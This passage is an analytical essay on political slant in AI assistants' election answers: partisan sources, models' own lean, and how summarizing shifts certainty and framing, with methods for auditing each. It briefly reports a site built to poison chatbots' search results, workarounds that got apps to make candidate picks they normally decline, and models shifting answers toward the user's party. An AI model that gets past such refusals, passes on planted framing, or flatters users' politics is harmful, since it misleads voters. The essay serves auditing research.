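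About 81 of the 168 answers cited one of the sites, and only one of those mentioned that the site was partisan. Leaving this out is a problem even when an assistant names its source. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives an example from Alaska, where a local newspaper traced a site called The Alaska Navigator to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group. An answer that begins "According to The Alaska Navigator" reports a framing instead of adopting it, but a reader who takes the site for a local paper will not know whose framing it is.

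The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard's analysts suggest this may be because the left-leaning sites post far more often. If so, the slant would be, in Kulshrestha and colleagues' terms, in the pool of available pages, and chatbots with no political preference could produce the same split.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject. According to Novaknown, it charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and Politico did not replicate the audit. A bigger reason for caution is that the analysts wrote the prompts from the sites' own coverage, so each site was likely to have a page that closely matched the question. The 48.2% applies to such questions, and the rate for election questions in general could be much lower.

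Two other news organizations used different questions and also found such sites in the answers. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR, Huo (2026) describes asking ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district care about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, with the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. Huo found that all 16 stories the Beacon had published were about McCann. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that 19 ChatGPT responses, about half of those in the test, cited the Beacon's network. Google's products did not promote the sites.

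The other test, by the Washington Post, concerned the Ballot Brief, a website one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers about the election. Werdmuller (2026) quotes the results in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on voter guides from nonprofits, but in the second round it often linked to the Ballot Brief. If Anthropic did not change the model between rounds, the difference must have come from the search results.

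A test by NPR and NewsGuard provides evidence against this view. They wrote 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots did surprisingly well, though some AI summaries in search engines called for more caution. Putting false pages on the web is therefore not enough to get their claims into an answer. Either the search does not return the pages or the model rejects their claims.

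But false stories are probably easier to stop than one-sided ones. A model can often find a correction to a false claim, or may have learned in training that the claim is false. The Beacon's stories about McCann could all be accurate. Their framing comes from what they leave out, such as the other candidates' plans, and fact-checking would not reveal the omission.

### What a list of sources leaves open

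A citation shows that the assistant offered the user a page, and usually that it had access to the page, but not how it used the page. An answer might cite a partisan site for the date of a debate and take nothing else from it. NewsGuard's analysts wrote that voters were getting "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries", but showing this would require comparing the text of the answers with the text of the sites, and the percentages count only citations. The comparison with Google News produced no answers to examine, because Minici and colleagues had told the models to return titles and links without commentary.

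Matching citations to sentences can be difficult too. *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (ADM+S Centre, 2026) describes an analysis of more than 17,000 Google results from Australia. Searches about political issues produced longer, more structured AI Overviews than searches about political news, but these longer Overviews often lacked prominent links inside the text. An auditor may know the sources of such an Overview as a whole without knowing which one a given sentence draws on.

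Outlet ratings add uncertainty because many sources have none. Media Bias/Fact Check covered only about half of the sources that Grossman and colleagues looked up for questions about US politicians. Of the covered sources, 10.6% in Google Search had a medium or low credibility rating, compared with 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. Rating the other half could easily reverse the small gap between Google Search and AI Overviews. New sites are especially likely to be unrated, and a partisan network can register one a few months before an election.

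A rating would mean little for some of the sources that assistants use most. Yahoo, the outlet Claude used most in the Senate study, republishes articles from many newsrooms, so a score for Yahoo is almost no guide to the slant of the article Claude read. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often returned pages from whitehouse.gov, whose slant changes with the president. The audience-based scores of Robertson and colleagues have the same problem.

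Even a newspaper with a steady political line prints articles that depart from it. Suppose the invented article about the displaced family appeared in a paper rated right of center, and the one about the developer in a paper rated left of center. Judged by the papers' ratings, an assistant that used only the first article would seem to lean right on the rent cap even though it repeated the tenants' case. Such errors don't average out in a single answer. They may average out across a whole audit with enough articles, but only if the outlets' articles on the audited topics are typical of what they publish.

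Rating each article separately would solve that problem but would not show whether the answer adopted an article's framing. The three invented answers about the rent cap frame it differently but link to the same two articles, so an audit of their sources would give all three the same score.

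## The view that the model brings its own slant

A slanted answer may also come from the model's own lean. Whether the rent cap is a good idea depends partly on how to weigh the interests of sitting tenants against those of people still looking for a home, and no web page can settle that. The model still has to put one group's interests first, and its training will tend to favor the same group whichever pages it retrieves.

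The model helps choose its sources, so its own slant could lead it to pick ones that match its answer. An auditor who compared the two would then blame the sources for a slant that came from the model's choice of them. There is plenty of evidence that models have a slant, less evidence that it affects which sources they choose, and very little that it changes their wording once the documents are fixed.

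### What models answer on their own

In mid-2026 the Washington Post put contested political questions to six models and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results:

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
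| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

GPT-5.5 gave a purely right-leaning answer only once. Gemini presented both sides 93% of the time and Claude 57%. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning answers twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

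The Post reached the models through their developer interfaces, without personalization, and limited each answer to 30 words, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* Neither account mentions web search. Models accessed this way usually search only if the tester enables it, so the answers probably came from the models alone. The word limit may have exaggerated the lean by cutting out opposing views that a model would have included in a longer answer. But Gemini fit both sides into 30 words, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. The Decoder also objects that the right-leaning position on some topics conflicts with scientific consensus. That objection doesn't apply to the death penalty, which GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek opposed and which most Americans have supported for decades.

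The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked ordinary Americans to judge the slant of the answers, shown in anonymous pairs. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views, with Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. According to Stanford GSB, the business school where Hall works, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Hall's *AI’s Political Architecture* describes a later run, on models available by late summer 2025, in which Grok came out as the most left-leaning. The published descriptions of the experiment don't mention search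 either.

With this method, researchers don't have to decide what counts as left, but it measures perceived slant. A reader may call an accurate statement slanted because one party likes to repeat it. Hall accepts that the method has such weaknesses, according to Stanford GSB. It helps that the researchers chose questions about values, and that even Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five major models in the later run.

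The lean looks milder outside the United States. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), six models wrote just over 148,000 texts on 107 issues before Sweden's 2026 election, and researchers compared each text's position with those of the Swedish parties. Most models ended up near the middle, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. In Denmark, a team led by Stephanie Brandl gave several models a questionnaire for election candidates, and the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) places them in the center or to the left of it. These findings may be compatible with the American ones, because the size and direction of a lean depend on which country's politics the auditor uses as the scale. A model that favors public health insurance is on the left in the United States but close to the consensus in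 Sweden.

### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic published evaluations in late 2025 that make their models look much more balanced than the Post's test does. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five wordings per topic, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scored the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 for five faults. One fault is presenting a political opinion as the model's own instead of attributing it to someone, which is close to adopting a framing rather than reporting it. Another is covering one side more than the other. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Strongly worded liberal prompts biased the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

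OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is little help in judging answers to a question on rent control. OpenAI left search out of the evaluation because it "involves separate systems for retrieval and source selection", so auditors can't use the results as evidence about answers produced with search on.

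Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which doesn't mention search, tests whether models respond to opposing political requests with equal thoroughness and helpfulness. Each pair of requests covers the same topic from opposite sides, such as one to argue for a Democratic health policy and one to argue for the Republican alternative. On 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

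Hall's readers had rated Grok the most left-leaning model a few months earlier, and both results could be right. A model can write equally good essays for both sides when users ask for them and still open with the tenants' case when a user asks what the rent cap would do. The neutral question matters more for inherited framing, because it leaves the choice of framing to the assistant.

Hall calls both evaluations serious work but objects that each company used its own model as the judge. Any lean the judge shares with the models it scores will look like neutrality. In Hall's experiments with Westwood and Grimmer, models' ratings of slant often differed from those of American readers. Anthropic checked its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of the pairs, compared with 85% among human raters in a similar exercise. High agreement shows the scores are repeatable,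 but two models trained on much the same text could also agree because they share a lean.

### Which of two articles gets the citation

None of these tests involves documents. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, gave models documents and looked at which ones the models credited. They took 2024 news events from AllSides, a website that rates the political slant of news, and found one article from the left and one from the right about each. GPT-4o then wrote a question that both articles could answer. This produced 1,340 questions and 2,680 passages of about 89 words each, from 169 outlets. In a sample of 50 questions, human judges found the two passages equally relevant 94% of the time.

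Each model received a question with both passages, the outlet's name after each, and an instruction to answer from these passages only and cite exactly one. Live search was off. The researchers ran every question in both orders, because models may favor whichever passage comes first, and repeated the whole experiment five times. Their measure is the Citation Preference Index:

CPI = (L − R) / (L + R) × 100

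L is the number of citations to the left-leaning passages and R the number to the right-leaning ones. The index runs from −100, when every citation goes to the right, to 100, when every citation goes to the left. At a score of 10, 55 of every 100 citations go to the left and 45 to the right, so the model cites the left 22% more often than the right. At 10.64, the highest score Dai and colleagues report, the figure is about 24%. They describe that score as the model being 10.64% more likely to cite left-leaning sources, which understates the relative gap.

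The researchers then removed the outlets' names, and in a third version swapped them, so that the text from CNN carried the name of Fox and the reverse. L and R always refer to the side that the text originally came from:

| Model | True names | No names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.81 | 2.08 | −0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 9.15 | 5.12 | 2.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.69 | 1.40 | −4.72 |
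| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.97 | 1.21 | −2.75 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.64 | 4.10 | −3.28 |

All five models preferred left-leaning sources. The preference shrank without the outlets' names, and in four of the five models it reversed when the names were swapped. The models therefore respond to a newspaper's name apart from what the newspaper wrote. An auditor who only listed the cited outlets would have attributed the preference to the sources.

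We can also use the table to roughly separate the effect of the name from that of the text. Suppose the text shifts the score by *t* points and the name by *n*. The score is then *t* + *n* with true names and *t* − *n* with swapped names, so half their sum gives *t* and half their difference gives *n*. For Qwen2.5 14B, the name accounts for about 7.0 points and the text for 3.7. For Llama, the name accounts for 5.7 and the text for 1.0. For GPT-4o, the text has the larger effect, at 5.9 points to the name's 3.2, so the paper's title doesn't hold for the strongest model in the test. Part of the text effect could be unrelated to politics, because a model with no lean would cite the left-leaning passages more if they happened to answer the questions a little more directly.

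Dai and colleagues ran the same pairs through six standard retrieval methods, which rank documents by how well they match a query. With the true names, the methods scored between −2.84 and 1.64, so the preference isn't a general feature of software that handles text. Telling the models to keep their answers and citations unbiased increased the preference for the left in nearly every case. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, however, found that an instruction to be neutral made the text of answers seem less slanted. A model's choice of citations and the slant of its prose may therefore respond differently to the same kind of instruction.

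The larger model in each family had the higher score. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, found a similar pattern when they gave models no documents and compared them with German parties on the Wahl-O-Mat, a popular voter questionnaire. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger models have more knowledge of media outlets. GPT-4o identified an outlet's side with 99.84% accuracy from the name alone but only 63.63% from the text alone, where guessing would give 50%. The gap probably overstates how badly models detect slant, since the researchers took the correct answer from ratings of whole outlets and many of the passages may not have been slanted. Still, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, also found that models detected slant poorly, often labeling neutral articles as left-leaning. A model that relies on the name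 has little information about a new site with a generic name, such as the Kalamazoo Beacon.

These scores have several limitations. The p-values that Dai and colleagues report, all below 0.001, come from the five repetitions, so they only cover the uncertainty in asking the same 1,340 questions again. The uncertainty is greater for a different year's news. If each question counts as a single independent choice, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, which puts the lowest score, 4.97, at the edge of what chance could produce. The models date from 2024, three of the five are small enough to run on a single graphics card, and assistants in late 2026 use much newer ones. The models also had to choose one article to cite per answer, which real assistants rarely have to do. A model with a very slight preference might cite both articles if it could, and its score would then be close to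 zero.

Preferring to cite an outlet is different from adopting its framing. One question in the dataset asks how many jobs the US economy added in December and what the unemployment rate was. CNN Business and Fox Business both reported 216,000 jobs and 3.7%. GPT-4o-mini cited Fox and GPT-4o cited CNN, but their answers are almost identical. Dai and colleagues counted citations and did not score the answers' framing, so a model could in principle have a CPI of 10 and still write balanced prose. The preference would still affect which outlets get credit and visits from the few readers who click.

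In a supplementary experiment, GPT-4o wrote each question from only one of the two articles, which made the question lean left or right. GPT-4o's own score was 24.44 for the left-leaning questions and −6.65 for the right-leaning ones. Across the five models, the wording of the question moved the score by 31 to 50 points, compared with 6 to 14 points for swapping the names. Some of the wording effect is simple matching, because a question written from one article will share its details. But if an assistant slants users' questions when it rewrites them, that could easily affect which sources it uses more than any preference for particular outlets.

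### Picking candidates with search on

The best recent evidence on what models look for comes from Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University. On October 21, 2026, the team asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, with search on, whom to vote for in 479 US races. The prompt named only the race and told the model to pick one candidate without hedging. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that the team asked about each race three times, for 1,437 answers per model. GPT declined 313 times and Grok 375. When the models chose a major-party candidate, GPT picked the Democrat in 97.4% of answers and Grok picked the Republican in 91.7%.

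The uniformity of the picks is the strongest argument here for a lean in the system. Candidates, local issues and local newspapers differ from race to race, so if the retrieved pages had determined the picks, the picks should have varied more. But Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. The two systems also found different material. Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers, the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23% and the social network X in 41%.

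The percentages measure how consistent the lean is, but not how strong. When a prompt forces a choice, a model that favors one party very slightly in every race will pick that party in every race. OpenAI replied that the test used the developer interface and explicitly demanded a recommendation, and that ChatGPT declines such requests. Parikh later used simple workarounds to get the consumer apps to answer, and their picks largely matched the earlier results. According to Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, Parikh considers how the models select search terms more important. A lean in those terms could also affect answers to milder questions, such as which issues matter most in this election.

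It is hard to say how much of this comes from the models themselves. Each model used its own company's search tool, and X belongs to the same corporate group as Grok, so the search tool may be why Grok receives so many posts from X. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers found extra, normally invisible instructions in some of Grok's requests. A company's instructions, its search index and the model's training could each produce a lean that looks the same from outside.

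Convovo also repeated the test with search off, using a prompt that now listed the candidates and their parties. Grok declined to choose all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in only 43. The recommendations seem to depend on searching, at least for Grok, but the prompt changed along with the search setting, and a model that declines to choose may still have a slant.

### Whether the lean survives the documents

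Grok's results show why it is risky to predict an assistant's answers from the model's lean. Readers in 2025 judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models, and in the Post's test it gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones. With search on, however, it recommended Republicans nine times out of ten. The three tests used different versions of Grok, and answering a policy question differs from choosing a candidate. Musk's company may also have changed the model between tests. But retrieval could account for part of the reversal, in which case the lean measured in the earlier tests did not persist under retrieval.

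Retrieval could weaken a model's lean because developers tell assistants to base answers on their sources. A model that defends rent caps unprompted might faithfully report ten retrieved pages by economists who oppose them. Retrieval could also leave the lean intact if the model uses only the one paragraph in those pages about displaced tenants.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's answers shifted slightly toward the user's own party, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, when its memory of past conversations was on, with no substantial difference in the sources. This shift depends on the user, so it isn't a fixed lean of the model, but it does mean that an answer's emphasis can change without a substantial change in what it cites. Comparing answers with search on and off could help show whether a model's own lean has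 the same effect.

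## The view that summarizing changes the framing

An assistant that reads ten pages about the rent cap and writes 120 words has to drop nearly everything in them. Suppose one page quotes two economists who think the cap may slow construction in some neighborhoods. The assistant might shorten this to "the cap slows construction", which is a stronger claim than the page makes. The need to be brief is enough to cause this change, even if the model has no opinion on rent caps. If condensing generally works this way, it will change emphasis, tone and certainty in similar ways whichever side the documents take.

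A summary that drops the economists also presents their framing as its own. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tracked this kind of loss in an invented news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. They told Gemini 3.0 Flash to pass the important parts on to another AI agent, then gave the result to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and repeated this for 100 steps. On average, 8.8 of 26 listed details survived. Names and places lasted best, while quotes, percentages and hedges (words like "may" and "likely") soon disappeared. In related experiments, texts with different degrees of certainty and emotion drifted toward moderate confidence, muted emotion and an analytical structure. People found the final versions more credible than the originals but less balanced, and remembered fewer facts from them.

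An assistant's answer involves one or a few such steps, not 100. Although most of the loss came in the first 20, the experiment indicates the direction of the change more reliably than its size in a single answer.

### How evenly an answer uses its cited pages

Huang and colleagues looked for selective summarizing in real products. They took 11,000 queries that people had typed into Google, on 11 topics from music to politics, and sent them to Google, to GPT-4o-mini with and without search, and to Perplexity running on a Grok model. Google showed an AI Overview for 57.8% of the queries.

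The researchers compared each system's answers to up to 1,100 queries with the full text of the cited pages. GPT-4o-mini split each answer into single factual statements, about 16 per answer. The researchers cut the pages into passages of about 100 words and used an entailment model to estimate the probability that each passage supports each statement. A page's score for a statement is the highest probability among its passages. The page's coverage is its average score over all the statements.

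They then adapted two measures from *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, in which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied summaries of several documents. Equal Coverage describes a single answer. If the answer cites K pages with coverage p₁ to p_K, and p̄ is their average, then

Equal Coverage = (|p₁ − p̄| + … + |p_K − p̄|) / K

Despite the name, a higher value means less even coverage. Suppose an answer about the rent cap cites the two invented articles and a forum thread in which small landlords discuss repairs:

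| Statement in the answer | Article on the displaced family | Article on the shelved apartments | Forum thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cap limits yearly increases to 3% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Rents have risen twice as fast as wages | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Steep increases are driving families out | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Builders oppose the cap | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Coverage | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The average coverage is 0.5, so Equal Coverage is (0.4 + 0 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.27.

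Coverage Parity measures whether a set of answers favors one kind of page. For each kind, the auditor averages the signed differences from p̄, so positive and negative differences can cancel, and takes the absolute value of the result. Coverage Parity is the average of these values over the kinds. In the example, the forum thread is at −0.4 and the articles average +0.2. If every answer looked like this, Coverage Parity would be (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3. If a second answer had the opposite differences, with its forum thread at +0.4 and its articles averaging −0.2, Coverage Parity for the two would be 0, although both answers would be equally uneven.

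Equal Coverage was 0.177 for AI Overviews and 0.164 for GPT-4o-mini with search. On the 338 queries where both systems had a usable score, the difference could be chance. The differences between kinds of pages are larger. In AI Overviews, coverage of pages with a negative tone was 13.8 percentage points below the average for the answer's sources, and coverage of social media and forum pages was 22.1 points below. Average coverage in the Overviews was about 45%, so a typical forum page got roughly half the usual amount. GPT-4o-mini with search cited almost no forums, and its coverage of negative pages was only 3.7 points below average, which could be chance.

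If these gaps are real, a link to Reddit under an Overview makes the answer look as if it reflects ordinary people's complaints when most of the text comes from elsewhere. But part of the gap could come from how Huang and colleagues calculated coverage. They used the highest score among a page's passages, which favors long pages because they have more passages. Pages under 200 words were 17.7 points below average in AI Overviews. When the researchers averaged the passage scores on a subsample instead, the gap for short pages shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1. If negative pages and forum threads tend to be short, or if the download captured only part of a thread, some of their gaps may have the same cause.

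A thread may also have low coverage because Google added its link late, not because the model read it and left it out. Huang and colleagues caution that an underused page may be redundant or less relevant. A negative tone is not a framing either, since a page about a war will probably sound negative whomever it blames.

An auditor interested in slant would do better with the original version of Equal Coverage, which compares groups of documents instead of single pages. Li and colleagues gave 13 models sets of news articles labeled left, center and right. The models scored between 0.078 and 0.127, where lower means more even coverage, and sentences picked at random from the articles scored 0.078. No model was therefore more even than random selection. But the random score also shows that any short summary will be somewhat uneven, so an auditor needs such a baseline before blaming the model.

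### Whether answers hedge less than their sources

Huang and colleagues also counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These made up 2.5% of the words in GPT-4o-mini's answers without search, 1.5% with search and 1.0% in AI Overviews. The researchers report that search reduced hedging by up to 60%.

Only the 40% drop compares the same model with and without search. The 60% drop compares GPT-4o-mini with Google's Gemini-based system, so the model, its instructions and the answer format changed too. Perplexity's result suggests that these differences matter a lot. Its Grok model also searched, but tentative words made up 2.2% of its answers, not far below the share for GPT-4o-mini without search.

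The 40% drop in the rate of tentative words is largely due to longer answers. GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 87 words without search and 140 with it. Multiplying these lengths by the rates gives about two tentative words per answer in both cases, so the answers with search were longer but hedged about as often. Words of certainty such as "always" and "never" also became rarer, falling from 1.0% to 0.7% of words. The answers became more assertive only in that the rate of hedges fell faster than the rate of words of certainty.

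All these rates describe the answers, not the source pages. Huang and colleagues conclude that the answers are "less hedged than the underlying sources warrant", but comparing answers with other answers can't show that. A model without search may hedge about who won a championship because it has too little information. If a search then finds a page naming the winner, a more confident answer is justified and faithful to the source.

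In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared model-written texts with their sources, though without web search. They had five models paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, rewrite the scientific ones as New York Times reporting and simplify the medical ones for patients. GPT-5.4-mini then judged which of two unlabeled texts sounded more certain. Its judgments were closer to the human average than a typical individual reader's were. The models changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific findings when paraphrasing them and 44% to 75% when writing them as news. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

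The direction depends on the model, however. These are the results for the largest models tested on the news task:

| Model | Raised certainty | Lowered certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |

GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it, so extra confidence isn't an unavoidable result of rewriting.

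Belem and colleagues also measured whether the models believed each scientific finding. If a model's opinions caused the changes, the model should strengthen the claims it agrees with and weaken the others. The researchers found no meaningful correlation between a model's beliefs and its changes. This is good evidence that a model can change a text without expressing an opinion, although its views may matter more on a political subject such as rent control.

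When the models reworked whole scientific abstracts, they also changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases, although the judge had less validation for this task. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three models summarize clinical notes for other clinicians. The summaries kept about half of the tracked conditions. Of those, 38% to 42% lost their original qualifier and became definite statements, as when "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia". Instructing the models to preserve uncertainty reduced this to between 24% and 29%. A developer could therefore lessen the problem with instructions, and two assistants built on the same model might differ in how much they hedge.

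### More framing than in human summaries

The findings so far mostly concern what summarizing removes. Pastorino and Moosavi found signs that it also adds interpretation. They collected 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems, ranging from small older models to GPT-4 and Claude. Three GPT models voted on whether each summary was framed, for example through blame, evaluative wording or selective emphasis. A linguist then labeled 320 of the summaries and settled doubtful cases with a second expert.

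The experts agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" verdicts and considered 16.3% of the supposedly unframed summaries framed. The researchers corrected for these errors. If *F* is the share of summaries that the three models called framed, the corrected rate is

0.778 × F + 0.163 × (1 − F)

An *F* of 60% gives a corrected rate of 53%, about the same as for human-written summaries of political news. Nearly all the more capable models exceeded that rate. In health and science, the human rate was 31%, and many of the larger models also exceeded it. Smaller models often framed less than people did, perhaps because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation.

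The correction assumes that the three GPT models make the same errors for every system. If they are more likely to label fluent prose as framed, part of the gap between large models and people comes from their errors. Longer summaries were also somewhat more likely to count as framed.

Pastorino and Moosavi did not compare the summaries' framing with that of the articles, which is the main gap for an audit of inherited framing. The South African meat story may itself have described a growing scandal, in which case the model inherited the framing and the human editor removed it. A high rate of framing can therefore support either the source view or the summarizing view. The results suggest that training matters. Models with extra training on human summaries from the same collection framed their summaries less often, by an estimated 8 to 19 percentage points, even though they had to compress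 the articles just as much.

### Counting changes between source and summary

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, did compare each summary with its source. They gave four models 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews to summarize and report that the framing changed in 21.86% of cases. But "framing" here means only whether GPT-4o-mini classified a text as positive, neutral or negative. Averaged over the four models, the changes were:

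| Change in tone | News interviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| From positive or negative to neutral | 13.0% | 14.7% |
| From neutral to positive or negative | 10.4% | 2.7% |
| From positive to negative, or the reverse | 0.3% | 2.6% |

Reviews mostly became flatter. With interviews, the same models removed tone from some texts and added it to others almost as often.

Some of these changes are probably errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the star ratings on 92% of a sample of reviews. If its errors on a review and on the summary were unrelated, about 15% of pairs would seem to change even if no summary altered the tone. For three of the four models, the measured rate of change on reviews was 14.5% to 16%. The errors are probably related, since a review that is hard to classify will often have a summary that is too, so errors should produce apparent changes in less than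 15% of pairs. In one example from the paper, a customer lists a tablet's good and bad points and then returns it. The judge called the review neutral and the summary negative, but many people would call both negative.

The count also misses changes of framing that don't change the tone. The invented articles about the displaced family and the shelved apartments both sound negative. A summary could replace one article's problem and cause with the other's, and Alessa and colleagues would record no change. All four models were already small or old by the standards of 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

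### Flatter and more framed at once

An answer can lose tone and gain framing at the same time. "The cap would discourage investment and reduce the supply of housing" contains no emotional words, hedges or quotes, but it defines a problem and names a cause. If the source attributed that view to builders, removing the attribution made the text calmer and more one-sided. The findings also rest on different comparisons. Ghafouri and Ferrara compared texts with their originals, while Pastorino and Moosavi compared models with human summarizers, so a model's summary can have less tone than the article and still have more framing than an editor's summary would.

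When a summary flattens a source's tone, an auditor can underestimate how much framing the assistant inherits. Suppose the auditor replaces an angry page by tenants with an angry page by developers, and the assistant writes a calm answer both times. A measure of tone would show no transfer, even if the first answer blamed landlords and the second blamed regulation. The auditor needs to score the problem, the cause and the speaker separately from the tone.

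When a framing appears in none of the documents, an auditor may suspect the model's own lean, but a habit of summarizing could also produce it. Checking how widely the framing recurs can help distinguish the two. A model that presents rent caps as a matter of private contracts, even with search off, probably has a lean on that issue, while one that describes every dispute as a "growing scandal", whichever side its documents take, more likely has a habit of summarizing.

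An average can hide increases and decreases in certainty that cancel out. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve meaning and certainty and not to add unsupported content, increases and decreases became about equally common. The average shift was close to zero, but the models still changed the certainty of about 40% of the texts. An auditor should therefore report how often answers depart from their sources in each direction, as well as the average.

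## How to measure whether an answer shares a source's framing

To count how often answers depart from their sources, an auditor first has to decide when two texts share a framing. Researchers have tried at least seven measures, most borrowed from other tasks, such as rating newspapers or sorting texts by topic.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet ratings | The usual slant of the outlets an answer cites | The wording of both the article and the answer |
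| Forced-choice stance | Which side a text takes | Framing in texts that take no side |
| Frame categories | Which aspects of an issue a text discusses | Who gets the blame |
| Loaded words | Vocabulary that one party favors | Paraphrases, and whether the text is quoting someone |
| Facts kept or dropped | Selection and omission | How the text interprets the facts it keeps |
| Text similarity | Shared topic and wording | Which side the shared words support |
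| Language-model judge | Any feature the auditor can describe | Whatever the judge itself gets wrong |

### Ratings, stances and categories

Outlet ratings are the easiest measure to use, but a rating near the middle of the scale is ambiguous. A newspaper may get one because both parties share its stories equally, or because it prints some stories that only Democrats share and as many that only Republicans share. Green, McCabe and colleagues (2025) compared the audiences of outlets and of single stories in *Curation Bubbles*, using 1.6 million Twitter accounts linked to voter records and data from Facebook. Outlet scores were least accurate for individual stories when the outlet looked moderate. Assistants rely heavily on news agencies and aggregators, many of which probably look moderate too.

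An auditor can measure which side an assistant takes by making it pick from a fixed list, such as "agree" or "disagree", or by having someone label its finished answer as for, against or neutral. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) objects to the fixed list because most users never impose one, and open-ended answers can be slanted in subtler ways. Models also adjust their choices to whoever seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models leaned left on three different questionnaires by default, but their answers shifted a lot when the prompt presented the user as a conservative Republican. Labeling finished answers avoids the fixed list but still misses framing that comes without a stance. For example, the invented answer that treats the rent cap as a question about private contracts would be labeled neutral.

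Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015) tried to measure framing itself in *The Media Frames Corpus*. Their student coders labeled thousands of US newspaper articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage using 15 categories, such as economic, legality, morality, fairness and quality of life. The coders highlighted the passages that matched each category and chose a main category for each article. The paper distinguishes framing from stance because supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage may both try to control whether people see it as a political, legal or ethical matter.

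Two articles can also share a category but disagree about who is to blame. One of the invented rent-cap articles covers rents and wages and the other covers shelved building projects, so a coder could reasonably label both "economic". *Generalizability of Media Frames* (2025) repeats an earlier criticism that such broad categories may not separate the framing from the issue. Entman's four elements (problem, cause, moral judgment and remedy) are more useful for this audit, although the auditor has to write out the possible answers for every new issue.

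### Words and facts

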